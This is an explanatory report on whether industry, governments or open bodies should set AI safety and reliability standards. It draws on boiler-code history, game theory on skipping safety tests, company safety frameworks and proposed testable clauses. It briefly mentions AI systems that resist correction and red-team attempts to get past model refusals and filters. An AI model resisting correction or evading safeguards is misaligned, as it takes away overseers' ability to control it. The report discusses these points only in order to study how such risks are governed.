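# Common safety and reliability standards for AI: should industry, governments or open standards bodies set them?

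## What is an AI safety standard, and who can make one?

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety standard is an agreed written specification of what an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, must do to keep people from harm. It is worded so that many parties can apply it and check compliance. Electrical plugs, crash helmets and lifts have had safety standards for generations. AI has only a few, most of them recent, and the people who want more disagree about who should write them.

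In June 2026 the heads of several AI companies met G7 leaders in Evian, France. There, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would work closely with other democracies. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, advises governments to accept the offer only if governments and civil society take part alongside the companies and the result is enforceable.

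People had the same argument about steam boilers a century earlier, and that case is simpler to follow. According to *140 Years and Counting*, a short history by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), no US state had a legal code for boilers in the 19th century, although explosions were common. On 10 March 1905, an old backup boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, blew up and shot through three floors and the roof, killing 58 people and injuring 117. Massachusetts appointed a five-man board, which published boiler rules for the state in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and published a 114-page code for anyone to use in 1915.

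### A standard and its neighbours

The official definition of a standard, from the online technical dictionary Electropedia (*standard*, 2013), is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. In everyday usage, people also apply the word to documents written by one agency or a handful of companies. Any comparison of who should write AI standards needs this broader sense, because requiring consensus by definition settles part of the question in advance.

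A law differs from a standard in that people must obey it. The legal scholar Coglianese (2022), in *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, defines voluntary standards as those that do not bind anyone by themselves and that come from outside government. ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022) explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade calls a voluntary document a standard and a mandatory one a "technical regulation". A voluntary standard can still come from government. For example, the US Justice Department's research arm writes a standard for bulletproof vests that no law obliges manufacturers to follow. Brookings goes further than either definition, holding that without enforcement "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". By that definition, ASME's 1915 code became a standard only when legislatures adopted it, even though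 its text stayed the same.

A company policy binds only the company that writes it, and that company can change it alone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes one called the Responsible Scaling Policy. A voluntary pledge is a public promise, often made by several companies together and usually too general for an inspector to check. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2025) notes that some AI companies have made voluntary security commitments, but that competitive pressure and inconsistent practice cast doubt on self-regulation.

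Benchmarks are easier to confuse with standards. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method that produces a number. Someone still has to decide what number is good enough and what happens to a model that falls short. Similarly, inspectors can test a boiler by pumping water into it and measuring the pressure, but they need a standard to specify how much pressure it must withstand before anyone may light it.

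### Four types

Standards differ in what they specify. A *management-system standard* covers how an organisation runs its processes. The main AI example is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. An organisation that follows it sets up roles, oversight and procedures for handling the risks of its AI, but the standard does not set a score that a model must reach.

A *performance standard* specifies the result and leaves the method open. For instance, UN Regulation No. 157 sets the shortest gap that a car's automated lane-keeping system may leave behind the vehicle in front, whatever software does the steering. A prescriptive standard specifies the method or design, such as the thickness of boiler plate. The White House Office of Management and Budget tells US agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible, but acknowledges that many standards contain elements of both (*OMB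 Circular A-119*, 2016).

A *testing-method standard* specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories can compare their results. ISO/IEC TS 4213 does this for classifiers, programs that sort things such as scans or emails into categories. It does not set a minimum accuracy.

An *interface standard* lets separately made things work together, as a common flange lets one maker's valve fit another's pipe. AI companies are developing the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools, and the Agent-to-Agent Protocol, which lets AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) communicate with each other. Brookings points out that such technical standards rarely address how a technology affects the people who depend on it. Rapid progress on interface standards is therefore poor evidence of progress on safety.

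### From a text to a change in conduct

Committees usually draft standards. Coglianese describes how this works at ASTM International, one of the largest standards bodies, with more than 12,000 standards. A task group writes a draft and sends it to a subcommittee and then a main committee, and the draft must win a vote at each level. Anyone who votes no must explain the technical reason in writing. The committee then either changes the text or finds the objection unpersuasive. Keeping a standard current can take more work than writing it. By 2001, the boiler code had more than 16,000 pages, and ASME counted over 800 active volunteers working on it at any one time.

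Such bodies approve standards by consensus, which the Office of Management and Budget defines as general agreement, "but not necessarily unanimity". In the United States, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private organisation, sets criteria for a fair procedure and has accredited more than 230 bodies that write standards, but it does not write product standards itself.

Companies next adopt the standard by deciding to build or operate according to it, and customers or regulators then want to know whether they do. Checking this is called conformity assessment, and it can range from a supplier's own declaration to laboratory tests and outside inspection. Certification is an outside body's written finding that the standard is met, and accreditation is the approval of that body as competent.

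*The National Board & ASME Guide* (2026), published by the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, describes a thorough procedure for boilers. A manufacturer that wants to stamp ASME's mark on its products submits a quality manual. A review team reads the manual, visits the shop and watches the firm follow it, on a real order whenever possible. ASME then issues a certificate that authorises the firm to use the mark, but expressly does not "approve" or "endorse" any particular boiler. Under a passage of the code that the Wisconsin Legislature reproduces, a separate inspector checks the boilers themselves. The inspector must have passed a written examination and work for an ASME-accredited agency, which may belong to a state, a city, a Canadian province or an insurance company.

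AI has the beginnings of a similar chain. Anthropic holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from Schellman Compliance, a certification firm, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB). In July 2025, ISO (2025) published a standard for the certifiers, ISO/IEC 42006, to make audits competent and consistent. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* includes it among the requirements for accreditation. Accreditors are national bodies, so a certifier with customers in several countries may hold more than one accreditation. BSI (2026) announced in March that it had American, British and Dutch ones. Checks continue after certification. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained its certificate in November 2024 and reports that a surveillance audit a year later produced no findings.

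Boiler and AI standards differ in how they are enforced. A boiler installed in the United States has to comply with state law, which state officials administer. A certifier can withhold or withdraw its certificate from an AI company that falls short, but nothing in ISO/IEC 42001 stops the company from selling the model. Mitch and colleagues studied seven US security regimes, in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found four elements critical: leadership and institutional capacity, requirements, verification, and enforcement. Compliance was less consistent where one of them was weak. A written standard provides only one of the four, the requirements.

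### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A legislature or agency can write a standard into law by naming it, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. Alabama's boiler rules, for example, list the 2017 edition of the ASME code for new construction, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *NB-370, National Board Synopsis*. By the early 2000s, every Canadian province and 49 of the 50 US states had adopted parts of the code by law. This method saves governments from writing thousands of pages themselves, but a law that names one edition doesn't change when the committee updates the standard. Standards bodies also usually keep the copyright and rely partly on sales for income, so citizens may have to pay to read rules that bind them. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31 pages of ISO/IEC 42006. The European Union links standards to law more loosely,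 by presuming that companies that meet a harmonised standard also meet the law.

Governments can use public procurement to encourage suppliers to meet standards. The Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to use consensus standards in purchasing and regulation instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical, and to report the exceptions. A supplier can ignore a standard in a tender if it can do without the government's business. Mitch and colleagues outline a version for AI in which developers would need a security authorisation to sell to federal agencies. They expect only moderate compliance because developers can opt out, and strict requirements would encourage some to do so.

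Private contracts can have the same effect between two firms. In *Cities Service v. Derby*, a case that Coglianese recounts, the parties to a crude oil sale agreed that an independent inspector would measure the oil by named petroleum standards. The inspector departed from those standards, and a federal court held that such a departure invalidates the inspector's certificate, even where the contract makes the certificate final. Insurers can have a similar effect by making compliance with a standard a condition of coverage. Boiler Connection's trade guide *ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code Overview* reports that insurers routinely require compliance with a fire-protection code for boiler burners in places where no law does.

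Finally, courts can give an industry standard legal effect by using it to judge whether a manufacturer took reasonable care, since it is often the most convenient benchmark available. Coglianese cites a Nevada case about an elevator injury in which the jury had to presume that the elevator's maker and owner were both negligent if it found that a breach of the industry's safety code had led to the injury. A standard can also protect a defendant. A federal appeals court let a power-saw maker use its conformity with a private safety standard as some evidence of due care, and Kentucky and Indiana law presumes, unless someone shows otherwise, that a product that met the standards of its day was not defective. Pennsylvania's highest court, however, upheld a decision to exclude such evidence in a case about an electric hoist, because negligence was not at issue. None of these cases involved AI,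 but if courts treat AI the same way, a standard could count against a company that never agreed to follow it, and a weak standard could protect companies that did.

A seat on a standards committee is valuable even when its standards are voluntary. The syllabus to the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) describes ASME's codes as "only advisory" but with "a powerful economic influence". The case arose after committee members used their position to have the boiler code interpreted against a competitor's product, and the court held ASME liable under antitrust law. ASCE's *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), written for civil engineers, treats the case as a warning about conflicts of interest, but defends committees that balance different interests and whose members disclose their own.

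### Three routes, and the bodies in between

An *industry-led* standard comes from companies or their associations, which control membership and the final text. A *government-led* standard comes from a public agency or a legislature. It may be compulsory, like the Massachusetts boiler rules, or optional, like the bulletproof vest standard. A *multi-stakeholder* standard comes from a process that is open to companies, public authorities, researchers and civil society, and that usually works by consensus.

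Few real standards bodies are purely industry, government or open bodies. Volunteers from across the pressure-equipment industry, including manufacturers and users, write the ASME code, and state governments give it legal force. The National Board is an association of the chief inspectors of the states and provinces, but it takes advice from a committee with places for insurers, boiler makers, users and organised labour. An industry body that writes and enforces rules under a government agency's supervision would also be a mixture. Labels can also mislead, since the option that Mitch and colleagues call "industry-led" would have "consensus-based multistakeholder governance".

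It is safer to look at four features of a standards body: who votes, who pays, who can veto and who enforces. ANSI's criteria call for openness, a balance of interests and no dominant party, yet Coglianese writes that businesses "create and control the decisions of standard-setting organizations". Both can be true if anyone may take part but mostly companies can spare the staff. Funding matters because a body may depend on membership fees, document sales or public money, and each source gives somebody leverage. At ASTM a lone objector can force a written answer but cannot veto the text, whereas a company that owns a protocol can refuse any change to it. A government outside the process also has a kind of veto, since it can decline to cite a finished standard in law. States enforce boiler standards, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 is enforced, at most, by whoever issued the certificate.

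This report compares the routes on legitimacy, speed and effectiveness. A standard is legitimate if the people it affects, including those outside the companies, have good reason to accept it because of who made it and how. Speed is the time from recognising a danger to having a text that companies can apply, and from a change in the technology to a revision. Massachusetts had rules three years after the Brockton explosion, while ASME took ten, but the Massachusetts rules applied only in that state and ASME's code eventually reached nearly every state. A standard is effective if it changes conduct and reduces harm compared with what would have happened without it. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code "outstanding", but a fair test would also need the record of equipment built without the code.

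## What gaps appear when each company sets its own safety practices?

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which dangers to test for, how to test, and what to do about a bad result. Many of the largest publish these decisions in a safety framework, a policy on which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. A careful company can do good work this way, but only on its own models, and it pays for that work alone while competing with companies that may spend less.

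### When skipping a test pays

In this example, two labs are about to release rival models. Each can run a full set of safety tests or skip them. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to each lab after costs, with Lab A's number first.

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | 5, 5 | 2, 7 |
| **Lab A skips** | 7, 2 | 3, 3 |

Lab A does better by skipping safety tests, whatever Lab B does. If B tests, A's payoff is 7 for skipping and 5 for testing, because skipping gets it to market sooner. If B skips, A's payoff is 3 for skipping and 2 for testing. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and get 3 each, although both would have got 5 if they had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

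A penalty for skipping tests can change this result. A lab whose rival tests gains 2 by skipping, so it will test only if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of detection) is more than 2. If inspectors catch half of the labs that skip, the fine has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. With an expected penalty of only 1.5, a lab whose rival skips does better by testing (a payoff of 2 rather than 1.5), but a lab whose rival tests still does better by skipping (5.5 rather than 5). The likely outcome is that one lab tests and the other doesn't.

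Labs that compete repeatedly can also punish each other for skipping tests. Suppose both labs test until one skips, after which neither tests again. The lab that skips gains 2 in that round and loses 2 in every later round, so the arrangement can hold if the labs give each round at least half the weight of the one before. It fails if they cannot see each other's testing, or if one thinks the current race is the last that matters.

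Now suppose that when both labs test, each gets 8 instead of 5, perhaps because large customers buy more from an industry they trust. If one lab tests, the other now does best by testing too, since it gets 8 rather than 7, so fines aren't needed. But if one lab skips testing, the other does better by skipping too, so both could keep skipping. With these numbers, each lab prefers to test only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to test. Publicly adopting a shared standard can give both labs that confidence, and neither then gains by abandoning it.

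The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal draw the same distinction in *International "Standards" and International Governance* (2001), separating coordination problems from cooperation problems. Coordination problems need only an agreement, because nobody gains by breaking it. Cooperation problems also need enforcement, because each party is tempted to cheat. Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli show in *The New Global Regulators* (2011) that even coordination produces losers, since companies whose practice differs from the chosen standard must pay to switch.

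Setting protocols that connect models to outside tools is almost purely a coordination problem. Testing before release could be either kind of problem, depending on whether joint testing is worth about 5 or about 8 to each lab. Buyers, insurers and courts can all influence that value. The table also covers only the labs, so it doesn't rule out two labs keeping to a standard that is too weak to protect the public.

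### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' own explanations since 2025 often resemble Lab A's reasoning. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The company dropped that commitment in February 2026. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone unless regulators stepped in.

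The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, assesses AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

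When companies revise their own safety frameworks, some changes are easy to miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compares successive versions of two companies' frameworks. Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some cases to a statement that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that substantially accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the pace of 2020–2024. The next version of its framework kept the level but removed the figure and the dates.

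Several companies also allow themselves to do less when a rival does less:

- OpenAI may adjust its safeguards in view of the risk from other developers' models. It must say so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm must not rise, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the others'.
- Google DeepMind may justify a release by how little risk it adds to what competitors' models already pose.
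- Meta set a threshold that applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which could exclude a model whose rivals already enabled it.
- Anthropic's earlier policy let it lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Under the 2026 policy it may still weigh how it compares with them, but its board and a separate trust must approve any decision in which that comparison plays a major role. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a whole appendix on commitments related to competitors.

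A reasonable argument for such clauses is that once a dangerous ability is on the market, holding back one more model prevents little harm and weakens the careful company's position. But when every company measures itself against the others, one company's lower safeguards become the baseline for all. In the two-lab example, such a clause is a promise to test as long as the rival tests. It can sustain an arrangement if the labs can check on each other, but otherwise suspicion alone may end it.

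Companies seem to recognise the problem. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each made this conditional on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to stop first, and none said what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

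A company that weakens its promises is not necessarily testing less. The institute's reviewers credited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with keeping up documented evaluations. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may improve its practice while simplifying its text, or may learn that its original commitment was badly designed. Anthropic explained its change at length, whereas xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for theirs. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

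### Results without a common unit

Companies don't agree on how much harm counts as severe. The table lists the definitions that the Future of Life Institute collected up to June 2026, along with the overall grade its reviewers gave each company.

| Company | Grade (score, maximum 4.3) | Harm the company's framework treats as severe or catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage |
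| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | "Severe harm", with no figure |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | Listed catastrophic outcomes, with no figure |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | No published framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | No published framework |
| xAI | F (0.65) | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage |
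| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | No published framework |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | No published framework |

An accident that killed 80 people would exceed Anthropic's threshold for deaths but not xAI's or OpenAI's. Anthropic's threshold comes from its compliance framework and matches the one in California law. But in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company uses "catastrophic" for something much worse, such as a threat to human existence, so readers can misunderstand the word even within one company's documents.

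Companies also use different tests. xAI sets a numerical limit for biological and chemical risk, using its own set of questions. Meta has disclosed no performance threshold in that area, and Google DeepMind describes its thresholds in words. If each company announced that its new model was below its threshold for biological danger, outsiders could not tell which model was safest. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calls each policy unique and singles out xAI and the start-up Magic for relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

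*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared five company frameworks with international risk management standards. It found that companies often leave basic matters unstated, including what they mean by risk, why they set a threshold where they did, and how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. Companies also differ on when they consult outsiders and whether they ask them for comments or let them test the model.

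To compare twelve companies' frameworks, Stelling and colleagues had to develop their own standard, a set of 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in fields such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Commitments to secure a model against theft were much more precise than commitments to prevent its misuse. Combining the best practices gave 74% for security and 40% for misuse prevention. The researchers suggest this is because security teams could borrow established methods from ordinary cybersecurity. If they are right, companies commit to more when a common standard already exists.

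These percentages measure how close a company's text comes to one demanding ideal, which SaferAI itself helped develop. They don't measure how safe the company's models are or whether the company does what it wrote.

The Future of Life Institute assessed more than the frameworks. It gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from safety tests to whistleblower protection, and surveyed nine companies, five of which answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged the grades. No company got more than a D+ for its plans to keep control of much more capable future systems.

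Some of the indicators are debatable. Companies get credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. The index also doesn't independently confirm SaferAI's findings, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI. Still, different weights would be unlikely to close the wide gap between C+ and F, and the finding that four companies have no published framework doesn't depend on the grades.

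### Buyers cannot see what they are paying for

Competition could reward safety if customers could recognise it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to explain how good products can be driven out of a market when buyers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a safe product costs 8 to make and is worth 10 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 3 and is worth 4. If half the products are safe and nobody can tell which, a buyer will pay no more than the average value of 7. Makers of safe products lose money at that price, so they leave the market or make their products less safe. Buyers then cannot get a safe product, even if they would have paid 9 for it.

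Buyers of AI, such as a hospital or bank choosing a chatbot, also struggle to judge companies' safety practices. They have fewer resources for the task than a panel of professors, and even experts have difficulty. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It could not assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this, and it often could not distinguish a company with poor safety from one that publishes little.

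Independent testers are beginning to help. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, launched an index on 1 December to help customers choose between models (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, in which testers try common tricks to get past a model's refusals. The score also counts how often the model answers harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would be safe but useless.

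The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where much depends on context. A hospital can use the index to learn how reliably a model refuses to help with an attack, but not how often the model gets a dose wrong. Buyers could learn more if an outside body certified products against a common standard, though only about the risks the standard covered.

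### The least careful company, and the gaps between companies

Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable model that will provide it. The risk to the public therefore depends more on the weakest safeguards than on the average, and one company's excellent testing cannot make up for a competitor's neglect. In the risk assessment section of the Future of Life Institute's index, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all received an F because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess. How much these gaps matter depends on how capable the companies' models are, and DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose companies for the index in April 2026.

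Companies can also miss risks of harm when one builds a product on another's model, because each company, and the user, can assume that someone else has checked. The model maker may know how its model behaved in tests but not what customers will use it for. The company building the product knows its purpose but not how the maker trained the model, and the user may know neither.

A model can lose safeguards when someone other than its maker runs it. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services, but it runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without the separate systems that screen for harmful content. An attacker could do the same, and a company that builds a product on a downloaded model has to decide whether to add such screening. A standard that applied only to the model's maker would not cover that decision.

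US state laws have not closed this gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on model developers. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have covered auditors and providers of computing power.

Military use provides one example. After a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

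Outside testing can also come too late to cover a company's own use of a new model. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders finished their tests only after a period of broad internal use. Anthropic's compliance framework mainly covers models the company releases to others. So staff may give a new model access to code and data before anyone outside has examined it.

### The case for letting companies differ

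Companies that try different methods can discover better ones, which is a good reason not to impose one set of practices too early. For example, Anthropic appointed an executive to oversee its framework, OpenAI set up a safety advisory group, and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, committed to annual external audits. Companies outside the five with the most capable models had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. If every company had copied the best single framework, each would have scored 34%, compared with the 54% available by combining the frameworks. Formal standards can also be slow to incorporate such lessons. Ziosi and colleagues note that ISO reviews its standards every five years.

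This argument is strongest where nobody yet knows what works. For example, companies have few proven ways to keep control of an AI system that resists correction, and the median score for such safeguards was 6%. The argument is much weaker for risk officers, internal audits and board committees, which banks and airlines have used for decades. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies have not adopted them. Others learn little from a company's experiments unless they can compare the results, so a common way of measuring and reporting may be useful before anyone can agree on a common limit. Learning from failure is also a poor way to manage harm that cannot be undone.

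Critics of early standards also worry that a single standard would lead every company to miss the same dangers. If two independent tests each miss 10% of dangerous models, together they miss only 1%, whereas running the same test twice may still miss 10%. But this helps only if each model takes both tests. If two companies each use a different test, each still misses 10% of its own dangerous models, although they are less likely to make the same mistake. Companies can also miss the same dangers without a standard. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The worry is most serious for a standard with a fixed list of tests that companies can train their models to pass. A standard that sets a minimum and also requires companies to search for new dangers would be less risky.

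Fixed rules can favour established companies, too. If testing and audits cost every company $5 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion but 50% for one with sales of $10 million. Large companies can also influence what the rules require. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice, and Anthropic had published a proposed framework explicitly to inform lawmakers.

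The concern about burdening small companies is greatest when a standard requires every developer to use an expensive method. American state bills reduce this concern by covering only developers above certain levels of computing power, spending or revenue. However, a small company can cause great harm if its model is capable enough, and exempting it by revenue leaves the public exposed to the least careful developer. Exempting developers based on what their models can do would avoid this, but regulators would then need a common test of dangerous capabilities.

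## What would a common standard have to specify?

A common AI standard would have to cover tests of dangerous capabilities, how often a system makes ordinary mistakes, and what its maker must tell other people about it. These requirements concern safety, reliability and trust respectively, and a system can do well on one and badly on another. A chatbot that correctly explains how to grow a pathogen every time is reliable but dangerous. A program that reads X-rays may be accurate, but a hospital has little reason to trust it if nobody can say which version is running.

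### Safety

The table lists seven subjects for a safety standard, each with an invented example of a clause that an auditor could check.

| Subject | Example of a checkable clause |
|---|---|
| Hazards | The developer assesses every hazard on the standard's list, and records how it searched for others and what it found. |
| Capability thresholds | A model crosses the biology threshold if novices using it complete a named planning exercise twice as often as novices using a search engine. |
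| Evaluations | Testers run the named tests with any tools that a determined user could add. |
| Safeguards | Two outside teams each spend 200 hours attacking the filters, and neither gets a full answer to any question on a restricted list. |
| Security of model weights | No employee can copy the weights alone, and the company logs every access. |
| Internal use | The developer completes the tests before its own staff give the model access to company code. |
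| Incidents | The company reports any incident of a listed type within 72 hours of learning of it. |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its maker's filters, so the standard's clause on safeguards depends on its clause on security.

Existing documents supply parts of this list. Ziosi and colleagues observe that ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, describes how to look for hazards but doesn't name any. Company frameworks name a few catastrophic hazards and include useful things the general standards lack, such as channels for reporting incidents and quick early tests that trigger fuller ones.

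In 2025, OpenAI's framework covered a risk only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes clauses easier to check, but it leaves out dangers that nobody has a good test for yet. A standard could instead make companies report such dangers and explain their precautions.

A standard can set its safety threshold as a number, as aviation does by allowing less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, compares choosing such a number to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. Engineers can measure whether a system meets the limit, but they can't determine by measurement how much risk other people should bear.

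A standard would also have to specify what a developer must do at each threshold. Meta's framework linked its thresholds to three decisions: stop development, withhold the model, or release it. ISO's guide to safety in standards calls for assessing the risk before and after adding safeguards, which makes it harder for a company to assume that a filter works.

### Reliability

AI developers often report reliability as a single accuracy score. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew on engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and cars to divide it into four parts: consistency, robustness, predictability (whether a system can identify when it is likely to fail) and the severity of failures. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general office-style tasks and simulated customer service. They ran each task five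 times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and deliberately made tools fail.

Over those 24 months, reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. The study used only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, so the pattern could differ in other uses.

A standard needs to measure both how often an agent succeeds and how consistently it performs. Under the researchers' formula, an agent that succeeds at a task a fraction *p* of the time has a consistency of (2*p* − 1)² on that task. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, so a high consistency score doesn't show that an agent works. Two agents with the same success rate can also differ in how useful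 they are. Suppose each completes half of its work, but one always succeeds at the same tasks and the other succeeds at random. Users can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but they have to check everything the second one does.

For an agent that handles refund requests, a standard could set four requirements:

- **Error rate:** no more than one wrong refund per 1,000 requests, with requests drawn at random from the past three months.
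- **Robustness:** rewording the requests lowers the success rate by no more than one percentage point.
- **Consistency:** at least 98% of requests get the right result in five tries out of five.
- **Updates:** after any change, the developer reruns 5,000 stored requests and explains every decision that differs.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes a model's behavior. It is the share of stored requests on which the new version makes a different choice, such as answering instead of refusing. A different choice may be an improvement, so it is only a reason to investigate. The measure also misses cases where a wrong answer replaces a right one. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which the developer declares beforehand what an update should affect, and any changed decision outside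 that area counts against the update. Average accuracy can hide such changes. An update meant for medical questions could change a tenth of a model's legal answers and still pass an accuracy test if the new answers were right as often as the old ones.

### Trust

Most people who rely on an AI system cannot test it themselves. They need documentation of its purpose and how its maker tested it, and a plain account of its limits, such as languages or patient groups left out of the tests. They also need traceability, a way to connect a test report or a harmful answer to the exact version that produced it. Finally, they need redress. For example, if a bank's AI system refuses someone a loan, a standard could require an employee with the power to reverse the decision to review it within 14 days.

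Traceability is currently weak. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documents of nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, and all nine used dated or numbered versions, but none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model customers were using was the one in the safety report. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the underlying model several times. Six companies' terms of service also restricted benchmarking or could discourage outside testing by prohibiting some competitive uses.

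The study covers only what outsiders can see. An auditor with access to a company's records might be able to match an answer to the test report for the system that produced it. A traceability clause could help outsiders do the same by requiring each answer to carry a code identifying the exact model, instructions and filters used, and requiring the test report to give the same code.

### One clause, rewritten

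Suppose a standard requires that a model be "adequately tested." One auditor might accept 50 questions written by the developer's staff, another might insist on 10,000 from an outside laboratory, and nothing in the requirement would show that either was wrong.

Now suppose the product is a chatbot that tells hospital staff the maximum safe dose of a drug. A better clause would be: "The developer shall ask 3,000 dosing questions, and no answer may be dangerous." Auditors could still disagree about how large an overdose is dangerous, whether a refusal counts as a failure, and whether last month's result covers this month's version. The developer could also ask one easy question in 3,000 slightly different ways. A clause that settles these points is much longer:

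A standard for a chatbot that answers hospital staff's questions about drug doses could require an outside laboratory to draw 3,000 questions at random from those staff asked in the past year, with no more than one per patient. The developer would not see the questions beforehand. The laboratory would put each question once to the exact version for sale, with the instructions, tools and filters that hospitals use. An answer would fail if it gave a dose above the maximum for that patient's age, weight and kidney function in a named edition of the national formulary. The chatbot could refuse no more than 60 questions. Two pharmacists would grade each answer separately, and a third would settle any disagreement. If any answer failed, the developer could not sell that version. It could submit one corrected version for a new draw of 3,000 questions, and would have to publish both results. The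 result would expire after a year, or as soon as the developer changed the model, instructions, tools or filters.

Two auditors with the same records should now reach the same verdict. Both could still approve a bad product, because the clause ignores doses that are too low. Making a clause precise often makes it narrow, so a standard needs many such clauses.

Companies rarely publish enough to apply even the simpler parts of such a clause. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) reviewed nine public documents on leading models and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests.

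### Proving a low failure rate

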